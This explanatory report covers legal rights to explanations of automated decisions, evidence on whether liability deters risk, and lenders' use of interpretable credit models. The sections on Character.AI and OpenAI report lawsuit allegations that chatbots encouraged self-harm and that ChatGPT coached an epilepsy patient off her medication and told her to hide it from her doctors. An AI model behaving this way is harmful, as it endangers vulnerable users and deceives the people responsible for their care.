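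The notices may still be less useful to some applicants. A woman told that "age of automobile" counted against her could once have argued that the factor disadvantaged a protected group and that the bank had a fairer alternative. Under the amended rule, she would need evidence that the bank intended to disadvantage that group. Lenders also have less reason to examine their models for such effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which asks a federal court to strike down the rule, alleges that two plaintiffs, consultancies that test lending practices for bias, have already lost work. One sells software that explains credit models. If the allegation is true, lenders had been paying for some of that scrutiny because of the threat of liability.

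PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 goes beyond the federal notice. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or account, and let them correct errors. State rules extend the law to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Showing customers all the data is different from giving reasons, because a customer who receives 600 data points may find a mistake among them but still not know which ones led to the denial.

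### The European right to an explanation

The EU's right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and applies well beyond lending. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

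Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each score and saying that a human made the decision. Data protection authorities have said since 2018 that token human review does not count, but somebody has to prove that the review was nominal.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed a related gap in December 2023, when it held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. The agency would describe its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If that were right, the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either firm, because the lender did not know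 how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court considered what the firm must then explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Metikoš and van Domselaar note in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) that the court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" and said the right's main purpose was to enable people to contest decisions. The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

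For the woman with the wrong payment history, such an explanation might be: "Without the late payments, you would have scored 150 and we would have approved the loan." This is more useful than the American notice, which names the factor but need not reveal how much it mattered. A firm can produce this explanation without an interpretable model, by rerunning an opaque one with different data. A post-hoc explanation that is merely plausible may not satisfy the words "actually applied", but Metikoš and van Domselaar consider it an open question how faithful an explanation must be. They think the answer depends partly on the purpose of contesting a decision, such as correcting errors or showing respect for the people affected.

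Trade secrecy can limit the explanation but does not automatically defeat the request. A firm that wants to withhold information must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The court rejected a national rule that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret.

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or non-financial damage, including distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the claimant must show that the breach caused her damage, although the damage need not be serious. The firm then avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. A customer whose application for a phone contract was correctly refused would probably recover little for a missing explanation, but regulators can fine a firm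 that breaches these rights up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR so that a firm could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would also let firms refuse access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection, which could affect claimants who use Article 15 to gather evidence for a lawsuit. The UK has already relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms there can automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them contest the result and obtain human intervention.

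### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act covers many decisions that fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because a human took part. Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and recruitment, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

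Metikoš and van Domselaar use courts to show how the GDPR right differs from Article 86. Few if any judges let a machine decide cases, so the GDPR right would seldom help a litigant. But many courts are trying software that helps judges research or draft, and Article 86 can apply to it. A bank also could not avoid Article 86 by adding a nominal human reviewer.

A lender could still give a fairly thin answer under Article 86. "The system produced a risk score, which our loan officer considered together with your income" describes the system's role without explaining the score. Courts will have to decide how much more the "main elements" require. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it gives no right to damages. It also covers only high-risk systems, so people are unlikely to benefit much from it before the delayed high-risk rules apply in December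 2027.

### When the government keeps the formula secret

US public bodies owe people reasons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process. Due process normally includes notice and a fair chance to object, and property can include a public job or a welfare benefit. Private firms do not have this duty.

The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores. The district used low ratings as a ground for dismissal. The software company SAS kept the method secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district would not promptly correct even a score it knew was wrong, because that meant rerunning the analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

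The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court let part of the case go to trial. The court rejected the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because a government policy only has to be rational. But it accepted that teachers might have been denied due process if they had no way to verify scores that could cost them their jobs. The judge wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the district might then have to give up the policy. The teachers got further by attacking the secrecy than the errors, the reverse of what would happen in a negligence case.

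The district settled that October. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 in legal fees. It is unclear how much of this was due to the ruling, because the school board had already failed to renew the SAS contract in 2016, during the lawsuit.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula that Idaho used to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When many budgets fell, the state's letters did not explain why, and officials called the formula a trade secret. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting the budgets while the case continued, because the letters probably gave too little explanation.

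Once the claimants' experts could examine the formula, they found serious faults in the data behind it. In 2016 the trial judge held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and ordered the state to fix it and give people a proper way to challenge their budgets. In a settlement the following year, Idaho agreed to develop a new method with the participants' involvement and to keep budgets at the earlier, higher levels in the meantime. The demand for reasons exposed errors that the people affected could not have found alone, and led to changes in the system as well as the letters.

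## How much do lawsuits change what companies and professionals do?

Idaho agreed to replace its budget formula after a judge ordered it to fix the old one. Deterrence is harder to observe than a defendant's response to a lawsuit, because it affects people who have not yet been sued. The most reliable measurements come from natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history exposes some people to lawsuits but not other, similar people. The best of these concern doctors and medical devices, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

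### Patients who could not sue their doctors

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used differences in who could sue US military hospitals to estimate how much care doctors provide because they fear lawsuits. The US Military Health System is a $50 billion-a-year programme for service members and their families, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*. Patients on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, but their families could, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital.

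Service members differ from their families in age and health, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore looked at places where the military had closed a base hospital, which pushed patients towards civilian ones. Active-duty patients who switched to civilian hospitals gained a right to sue that their families already had.

Suppose, using invented figures, that after a closure the average cost of a hospital stay rises from $10,000 to $10,300 for family members and from $10,000 to $10,800 for active-duty patients. The $300 increase for family members reflects the change of hospital. The additional $500 for active-duty patients is the estimated effect of liability, as long as nothing else affected the two groups differently. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

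Immunity from lawsuits lowered inpatient spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients, according to evidence that Frakes and Gruber describe as suggestive. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the difference seems to come from diagnostic tests.

This extra care, known as defensive medicine, differs from defensive documentation because the patient actually gets the test. On this evidence, though, the tests did patients little good. The nurse in the earlier example prevented one injury in 25,000 patients and was well worth her wages, but a study of average outcomes could easily miss a benefit that small. The 5 percent may also be too low. Families who sue over care in a military hospital sue the government rather than the doctor, so even the comparison group's doctors had less to fear than civilian doctors do.

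The result is a better guide to what doctors will do with an AI score than to what hospitals will buy, because doctors seldom pay for the extra tests they order, while a hospital must pay to replace an opaque triage model or give its staff more time to check scores. Fear of a lawsuit might well have led the emergency doctor to order an electrocardiogram for the woman with jaw pain without leading anyone to reconsider the model.

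### Suppliers who left, and doctors who wanted better equipment

Liability can also drive firms out of a market. Around 1990 Vitek, which made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon, went bankrupt after many of the implants failed, and patients sued DuPont instead. Suppliers of such materials earned very little from implants compared with the cost of defending a lawsuit, and several stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

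*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used difference-in-differences to measure what followed. Innovation in medical implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers, the class of plastics involved, did not change significantly. The decline therefore occurred among firms further down the supply chain, including many that no patient had sued. The study measured innovation rather than safety, so the implants that disappeared could have been good, bad or both.

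Some AI developers are in a similar position. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers may earn almost nothing from hospitals that use it for triage. If one wrong triage score could cost the company $1 million, its cheapest response is to forbid medical use in the licence, which doesn't make the model easier to understand.

In a later study of lawsuits themselves, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) matched suits against leading medical device firms with the products those firms launched. After patients sued a firm, it and other firms selling the same category of device became less likely to introduce new products. They found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting, so the firms evidently kept inventing. The firms may have launched fewer products because they were testing for longer, which would be good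 for patients, or because they had given up on useful products.

Liability had the opposite effect on innovation when it fell on doctors. Many US states cap damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) compared medical device patents across states and years and found that inventors patented less where such caps applied. The reduction was roughly 14 percent in an earlier version of the paper. Galasso and Luo suggest that doctors who worry about malpractice claims want equipment that makes claims less likely, and that a cap weakens this demand. The effect was strongest in the fields where doctors faced the highest risk of a claim, which supports their explanation. The caps did not seem to change the number of inventions of the very highest or lowest quality.

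This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that liability will increase demand for interpretable models. It suggests that hospitals' fear of lawsuits can influence developers through what hospitals buy, even if nobody can sue the developers. But a patent count doesn't show whether a device prevents injuries or mainly produces a good record for the defence, and a triage model with a SHAP display might appeal to hospitals because it produces such a record.

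### What Character.AI changed

For AI firms, the evidence is much weaker and consists mostly of what they did after families sued them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the court treated parts of the app as a product. Other families sued in December 2024 and September 2025. After the suits, the company added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), which carries a CNN report. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its bots, though they could still create one-time stories or videos. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

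The age limit was a real and probably expensive change, since conversation was the app's main feature. But it resembles the polymer suppliers' response more than a safety improvement, because the company withdrew its riskiest product from its riskiest customers and could leave the chatbot unchanged for adults.

It is hard to say whether the bots themselves became safer. A suit by Kentucky's attorney general describes conversations from 2025 in which they allegedly encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, though one journalist's attempts are a small test. In the meantime, the company had also begun adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*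 (2026). This was the only reported replacement of the underlying model, and the company made it to save money, a motive unrelated to liability.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its finances suggest that lawsuits were not the main cause. According to figures from the chief executive's court declaration, reported by 404 Media and relayed by Bot Mutiny, the company spent $10 million a month on computing alone in 2025, while its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said legal costs had contributed but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

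Bankruptcy also weakens the deterrent effect of damages, and in the autumn the pressure came from state officials instead. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block a sale that included users' chat histories, saying that 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer for the platform, at over $32 million, and said that the buyer would not receive under-18 accounts or their data. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

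### What OpenAI changed

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Parents could switch off features such as ChatGPT's memory and be notified when OpenAI's systems detected acute distress in their child (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). Later steps included special rules for how the model treats under-18s and a system that predicts users' ages (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*).

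In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may alert if it detects a serious risk of self-harm (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The teen version, released in August, reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, lets families set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and has stronger protections against the chatbot expressing personal feelings towards them. OpenAI applies these protections to anyone its age-prediction system takes to be under 18, whatever birthdate the person gave.

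None of the reported changes at either company helps anyone understand why a chatbot produced a particular reply. OpenAI moved away from explainability in one respect, by using another AI system to estimate users' ages.

Trusted Contact is the clearest case of adding human reviewers. Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults* quotes OpenAI as saying that trained people review every notification before it is sent, and that the company aims to complete each review in under an hour. These reviewers can stop a false alarm, but they do not check ChatGPT's replies before the user reads them, so a harmful answer would still reach the user. They also become involved only if the software detects a problem.

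It is also unclear how well the newer protections work. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, called it an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that parents were not getting the warnings they expected.

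Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. As with HeartWise, a company can respond to such a charge partly by changing its claims. The private cases were still before a San Francisco court at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

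IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) describes a recent suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for stopping the drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. They also argue that OpenAI set a hard limit to protect copyright but let users override its medical guidance. If that is true, OpenAI may have been stricter where it faced wealthy and well-organised claimants, or it may simply have found copied text easier to block than bad medical advice.

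### Did the lawsuits cause these changes?

Most of the changes came soon after a lawsuit, but other pressures were building at the same time.

| Change | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | Raine, August 2025 | Letter from 44 attorneys general to AI companies, August; Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September |
| Character.AI's limit on under-18s, October 2025 | Several families, September 2025 | The same letter and inquiry; a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors, October |
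| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | About two dozen suits by July 2026 | Florida's suit against OpenAI, June |
| Exclusion of minors' accounts from Character.AI's sale, December 2026 | Five cases settled in January 2026 | Objections from 42 attorneys general, November |

The lawsuits, the official inquiries and the news coverage also all arose from the deaths of young users. A company horrified by those deaths, or worried about losing customers, might have made the same changes even if nobody had been able to sue. Character.AI had brought in a new chief executive in 2025 to help improve its reputation on safety, Egypt Independent reports, and Senate Democrats were already investigating the company that year.

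Lawsuits probably contributed. They tied names, chat logs and possible damages to a problem that the companies could otherwise have discussed in general terms. The parental controls came within weeks of Raine, but the timing doesn't establish how much the lawsuits contributed. The exclusion of minors' accounts from the sale was much more likely due to the attorneys general than to tort claims.

### What a better study would compare

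Military hospitals still treat patients who can sue alongside patients who cannot. Where such a hospital uses a triage model, the same doctors see the same model's scores for both groups. Researchers could compare how many of the model's errors the doctors catch in each group and how much they write in the file. If liability produces real review, doctors should catch more of the errors that affect family members. If it produces defensive documentation, only the notes would be longer. (Since 2020 active-duty patients have been able to claim compensation from the Defense Department, though not in court, so the contrast is weaker than it was.)

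That design could not show whether liability affects the choice of model, because a hospital normally buys one model for everybody. It would be more useful to compare states that introduce a damages cap with states that do not. Suppose the share of hospitals with an interpretable triage model rises from 20 to 24 percent in the states that introduce a cap and from 20 to 30 percent in the others. The cap would then have lowered the share by an estimated 6 percentage points, if the share had been changing at the same rate in both groups beforehand and neither group adopted new AI rules in the same period.

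From 9 December 2026, researchers could compare developers of medical AI, who will face the presumptions in the EU's new product liability directive, with developers of credit models, who mostly will not. This would work at least in countries that meet the directive's deadline. Researchers would have about a year before the AI Act's duties for credit models start to make the two groups harder to compare.

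Chatbots are harder to study, because a company like OpenAI offers much the same model everywhere. Comparing firms that families have sued with firms they haven't could miss an effect on the whole industry, since unsued firms may react too, as they did in the medical device study. Comparing types of harm is more promising. Researchers could send several chatbots the same test conversations every month, some about suicide, the subject of the early suits, and some about dangers over which nobody has yet sued. If the chatbots improved faster on suicide, that would suggest the lawsuits had an effect, although attention from newspapers and regulators could also explain it. Ideally the tests would have begun before October 2024, but researchers can now test the chatbots of that time only if the companies kept the old versions.

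## Has liability led lenders to use interpretable models?

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and applicants can sue if the notice is missing or inaccurate. If legal pressure makes firms choose models that people can understand, the effect should be easiest to see in consumer credit, since families have been suing chatbot companies for only about two years. But the pressure on lenders comes from a statute that covers correct refusals as well as harmful ones, so an effect on lenders would not prove that negligence law has the same effect on hospitals.

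Lenders have been slow to let opaque models make credit decisions, and banks have been slower than other lenders. The evidence suggests that bank supervisors are a bigger reason for this than private lawsuits, but nobody seems to have measured either effect properly.

### How a lender finds its reasons

A bank using a scorecard reports the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group. These factors are easy to identify because the points for one factor do not depend on the others. Interpretable models that add up a separate curve for each input work in much the same way.

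Other lenders put constraints on a more complex model. A monotonic constraint forces predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises, so another missed payment can never lower it. This makes the notice easier to word. Without the constraint, a model may learn that people who use almost none of their credit and people who use nearly all of it are both riskier than those in between. The reason "credit usage too high" would then be false for some applicants, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) from FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology. But constraints alone do not make a model interpretable, because a constrained model can still combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow.

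Lenders often use SHAP for opaque models. In its simplest form, SHAP starts with an approved applicant and changes the inputs one at a time to those of the refused applicant, recording how much the predicted risk changes at each step. These amounts can depend on the order in which the inputs are changed, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

Suppose a model has three inputs. It predicts a 3 percent risk of default for a typical approved applicant, who has missed no payments, uses 20 percent of her credit limit and has a 12-year credit history. A missed payment adds 3 percentage points, using 90 percent of the limit adds 4, and a history of only two years adds 2. A missed payment and heavy credit use together add a further 6. An applicant with all three problems has a predicted risk of 18 percent, and the bank refuses her because it refuses anyone above 10 percent.

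The extra 6 points appear only when both inputs have changed, so SHAP attributes them to whichever input it changes second. Averaging over the two orders gives each input half, so missed payments contribute 3 + 3 = 6 points and credit use contributes 4 + 3 = 7.

The bank could instead compare her with someone who only just passed. That applicant has the same heavy credit use and short history but no missed payments, and a predicted risk of 9 percent.

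| Input | Refused applicant | Typical approved applicant | Contribution | Just approved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Credit limit used | 90% | 20% | 7 | 90% | 0 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 12 years | 2 | 2 years | 0 |
| Predicted risk | 18% | 3% | 15 | 9% | 9 |

The main reason for the refusal is her credit use in the first comparison and her missed payment in the second. Both answers describe the same model accurately, but the second would leave out her credit use, which she could change. Paying her balance down to 20 percent of her limit would cut her predicted risk to 8 percent and get her the loan.

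Lenders usually compare an applicant with a group. Many SHAP programs use a random sample of applicants by default, but FinRegLab reports that many lenders use approved applicants instead. Others use everyone who applied, or measure how far the applicant fell below the highest possible score.

Explaining a model with three inputs requires eight predictions, but 20 inputs would require about a million, so the software has to approximate. Similar inputs can also crowd other reasons off the notice. In one of FinRegLab's examples, the four largest contributions all come from late card payments, counted over different periods and on different kinds of card. Listing them separately would use up all four reasons on the notice. Adding them together leaves room for high credit use, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy. But too broad a group can hide which inputs the model used.

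### What lenders chose

FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) draws on interviews with lenders, vendors, consumer advocates and others. Banks and nonbanks commonly used machine learning to find useful variables, which they then put into an ordinary logistic regression. This let them keep a familiar model for the decision itself.

Fewer lenders made credit decisions with machine-learning models, mostly for credit cards and unsecured personal loans. They used decision trees, neural networks and combinations of several models. Some chose transparent designs, while others used opaque models with post-hoc explanations. The survey gives no counts, so it does not show which approach was more common. Nonbanks had generally gone further with machine learning than banks, and one auto lender had increased its inputs from 23 to more than 2,000. Most small and mid-sized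 banks were still deciding whether machine learning was worth the cost.

The 2026 framework came out of discussions among banks in a working group convened under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to the framework, most lenders combine constraints with post-hoc tools, though the mix varies widely. Banks still tend to use fewer inputs than nonbanks, partly to keep their models interpretable. They also want to avoid the cost of checking the data for every input and the risk that a model with too many inputs will fit quirks in old data. A bank might therefore choose a simpler model even without legal pressure.

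The framework mainly reflects what large banks told each other in a forum linked to their regulator, and it gives no counts either. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 75 percent of UK financial firms were using AI and that 46 percent of those firms only partly understood the technology. But the survey covered every use of AI in finance, so it does not show how many firms use models they do not understand to refuse loans.

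### Do the tools name the right reasons?

If post-hoc explanations are reliable, a lender can write lawful notices without an interpretable model. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint project between FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. They trained four models on US credit records from 2009 to 2017. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 inputs, while a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, which adds up the results of many decision trees, each used 652.

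Seven companies that sell diagnostic tools took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four tools built from free software. Each tool had to identify the four inputs most responsible for each of 3,000 refusals.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusal, so the researchers used two indirect tests. First, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. Second, they changed the four inputs in the refused applicant's favour and checked whether the model would approve her.

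| How the tool chose four inputs | Matching applicants approved, complex models | Matching applicants approved, logistic regression | Refusals reversed by changing the inputs, complex models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, counting only inputs that raised risk | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP did well in the matching test, while LIME was only slightly better than picking inputs at random. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, which may be why it did better on the logistic regression. On that model, LIME reversed 16 percent of refusals and SHAP reversed 9 percent.

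One vendor ranked SHAP values by size and ignored their direction, so its tool could list a factor that had counted in an applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her. A lender that bought such a tool could unknowingly send out thousands of misleading notices.

Even the better tools often disagreed. On the complex models, any two of the successful SHAP tools shared an average of only 1.8 of their four reasons. Most of the disagreement disappeared once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as different measures of late mortgage payments.

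These results suggest that a careful lender can get useful reasons out of an opaque model. They do not show that the final notices would be accurate, because the data provider required the researchers to hide the descriptions of some inputs from the companies, so the researchers could not test the wording that applicants would read. The researchers also concealed which company produced which result, so a lender cannot use the study to avoid the worst products. The funders included the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, Flourish Ventures and JPMorgan Chase, which has an obvious interest in the question.

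### The case for each side

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of interpretable models. An online textbook chapter, *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, summarises the argument for them. When a scorecard is wrong, someone can identify the line that caused the error. An opaque model's explanation comes from a separate, post-hoc method, so it can be wrong even when the decision is right. That is a serious objection in lending, where the reasons given must be accurate. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) complain in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that most research on explainable AI still focuses on post-hoc methods.

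Supporters of complex models reply that accuracy matters more to borrowers and lenders than interpretability, and that regulators accept post-hoc explanations if the lender has validated them. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. In the tests by Blattner and colleagues, XGBoost scored 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820, so XGBoost would rank about five more of every 100 such pairs correctly. Some people whom the simpler model wrongly refuses would then get a loan, which is worth more to them than a clear explanation of a refusal.

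But lenders have other options. Companies in the study also built six models, including an XGBoost model with monotonic constraints and a model with only 20 inputs that its maker designed to be easier to interpret. All six scored between 0.844 and 0.871. The study does not report which score belongs to which model, but even the lowest score closes 0.024 of the 0.051 gap between the logistic regression and XGBoost. If the 20-input model is in fact easier to interpret, a lender can get a good part of the extra accuracy from a model that people can understand.

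Much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Upstart, an online lender, reported that its model would have led to 75 percent fewer defaults than the models of three large US banks. An academic study of US mortgages, which FinRegLab also cites, found that a random forest improved AUC over logistic regression by at most 1.4 percent. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is a good reason to be wary of Upstart's figure.

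The companies in the diagnostic study benefit if lenders adopt models that need their software. People at two of them, H2O.ai and SolasAI, and at the lender Discover helped write *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*. That paper presents interpretable models and post-hoc explanations as the two main ways to make machine learning transparent. Supporters of constrained models can have commercial interests too. FICO, which sells credit scores, has promoted ways of making neural networks explainable, and Fang works for a consultancy as well as a university.

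### Lawsuits or bank supervisors?

Bank supervisors have their own reason to worry about opaque models, because a bad credit model can lose a bank a lot of money. Under guidance dating from 2011, they expected banks to have independent staff challenge a model's design before using it. Some banks make their developers build a traditional model for comparison, so that the developers have to justify using a more complex one.

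Blattner and colleagues cite a 1997 OCC document specifically on credit scoring when they explain that a developer has to show an intuitive, defensible link between each relationship in the model and the risk of default. This comes much closer to requiring an interpretable model than the law on refusal notices does, because that law does not make lenders explain why a factor matters.

Comparing banks with nonbanks helps to separate the influence of liability from that of supervision. Both must give reasons for refusals, and applicants can sue either, but only banks were subject to the supervisors' guidance on models. In 2021, FinRegLab gave the lack of such requirements as one reason nonbanks used more complex models. It also listed less consistent examinations, newer technology and investors who wanted technological change, so supervision may explain only part of the difference. Because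 both groups face lawsuits, the comparison cannot show how complex their models would be if nobody could sue.

Comparing different uses of AI within the same bank would provide better evidence of the effect of the duty to give reasons. Banks have used machine learning to detect card fraud for decades, but have been much slower to use it to approve loans. FinRegLab suggests that lenders may worry less about transparency when they raise a customer's credit limit on their own initiative, because an increase, unlike a cut, requires no notice. If a bank used opaque models for increases and interpretable ones for cuts, the duty to give reasons would be a likely explanation, because the same supervisors oversee both.

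In a 2019 Aite Group survey cited by FinRegLab, executives at lenders named explaining a model's results, especially refusals, as the biggest challenge in using AI for credit decisions. This is probably the best evidence that the duty to explain refusals has limited lenders' use of opaque models. It does not show that private lawsuits had this effect, because regulators also enforce the duty, and the cap on punitive damages makes class actions a modest threat to a large lender.

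Other accounts also emphasise regulators. WatersTechnology's *Show your workings* reports that banks have held back from using machine learning in lending because it is difficult to explain to regulators and senior managers. *Unlocking the Black Box* (2025) says oversight by the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implicitly favours interpretable models, but it groups supervision of models with enforcement of the notice rules.

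A bank that simplified a model to satisfy its supervisor may also have been responding partly to the threat of a lawsuit. The 2011 guidance told banks to manage the harm that a faulty model could cause, and FinRegLab gives legal liability as an example of such harm.

### What has changed since 2025?

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its circular on complex algorithms and said it was cutting back enforcement, but applicants kept their right to sue. If lenders had then moved quickly to opaque models, that would have suggested that the regulator had restrained them more than private lawsuits had.

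There is no clear sign of such a move. FinRegLab's framework, published 11 months later, still treats specific and accurate reasons as a legal requirement and describes how lenders can test them, for example by changing the inputs behind a stated reason and rerunning the model. But a guide to good practice would probably look much the same even if some lenders had become careless. Banks are also slow to develop and validate new credit models, so 11 months may be too short to see a change.

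A larger change came on 17 April 2026, when the main federal bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still says complexity adds to a model's risk, but mentions interpretability measures only as one way to assess a model, alongside comparing it with other models. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 document on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

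Applicants can still sue banks over bad notices, so researchers now have a better chance to isolate the effect of supervision. If supervisors were the main restraint, banks' credit models should become more complex over the next few years and start to resemble those of nonbanks. If banks keep their models simple, the duty to give reasons or their own business interests probably mattered more. Nonbanks would be the comparison group, because their models may also become more complex as the technology improves. The July 2026 changes to the credit discrimination rules apply to both groups, so they should distort this comparison less than changes that applied to only one.

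## How do jurors judge professionals who use AI?

A doctor who disagrees with an AI has to guess how jurors would judge her if the patient came to harm, because jurors don't publish their expectations the way bank supervisors do for credit models. Her guess matters even though most malpractice claims settle, because both sides negotiate based on what a jury would probably have decided. If she expects more blame for overriding the AI than for following it, she has a reason to follow it even when she suspects it is wrong.

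### When following the AI is the safer choice

Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, model this incentive mathematically. They start with an AI, the "Oracle", that gives a diagnosis without reasons. A doctor who follows it when it is right, or overrides it when it is wrong, owes nothing. If she overrides it when it is right, she bears the full loss, −L. If she follows it when it is wrong, she bears a shared loss, X, between −L and 0. She can argue that a careful doctor might have reached the same conclusion as the AI, or that the developer sold a defective product.

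If p is the chance that the AI is right, her expected results are

following = (1 − p) × X

overriding = −p × L

and following is safer when

p > X ÷ (X − L)

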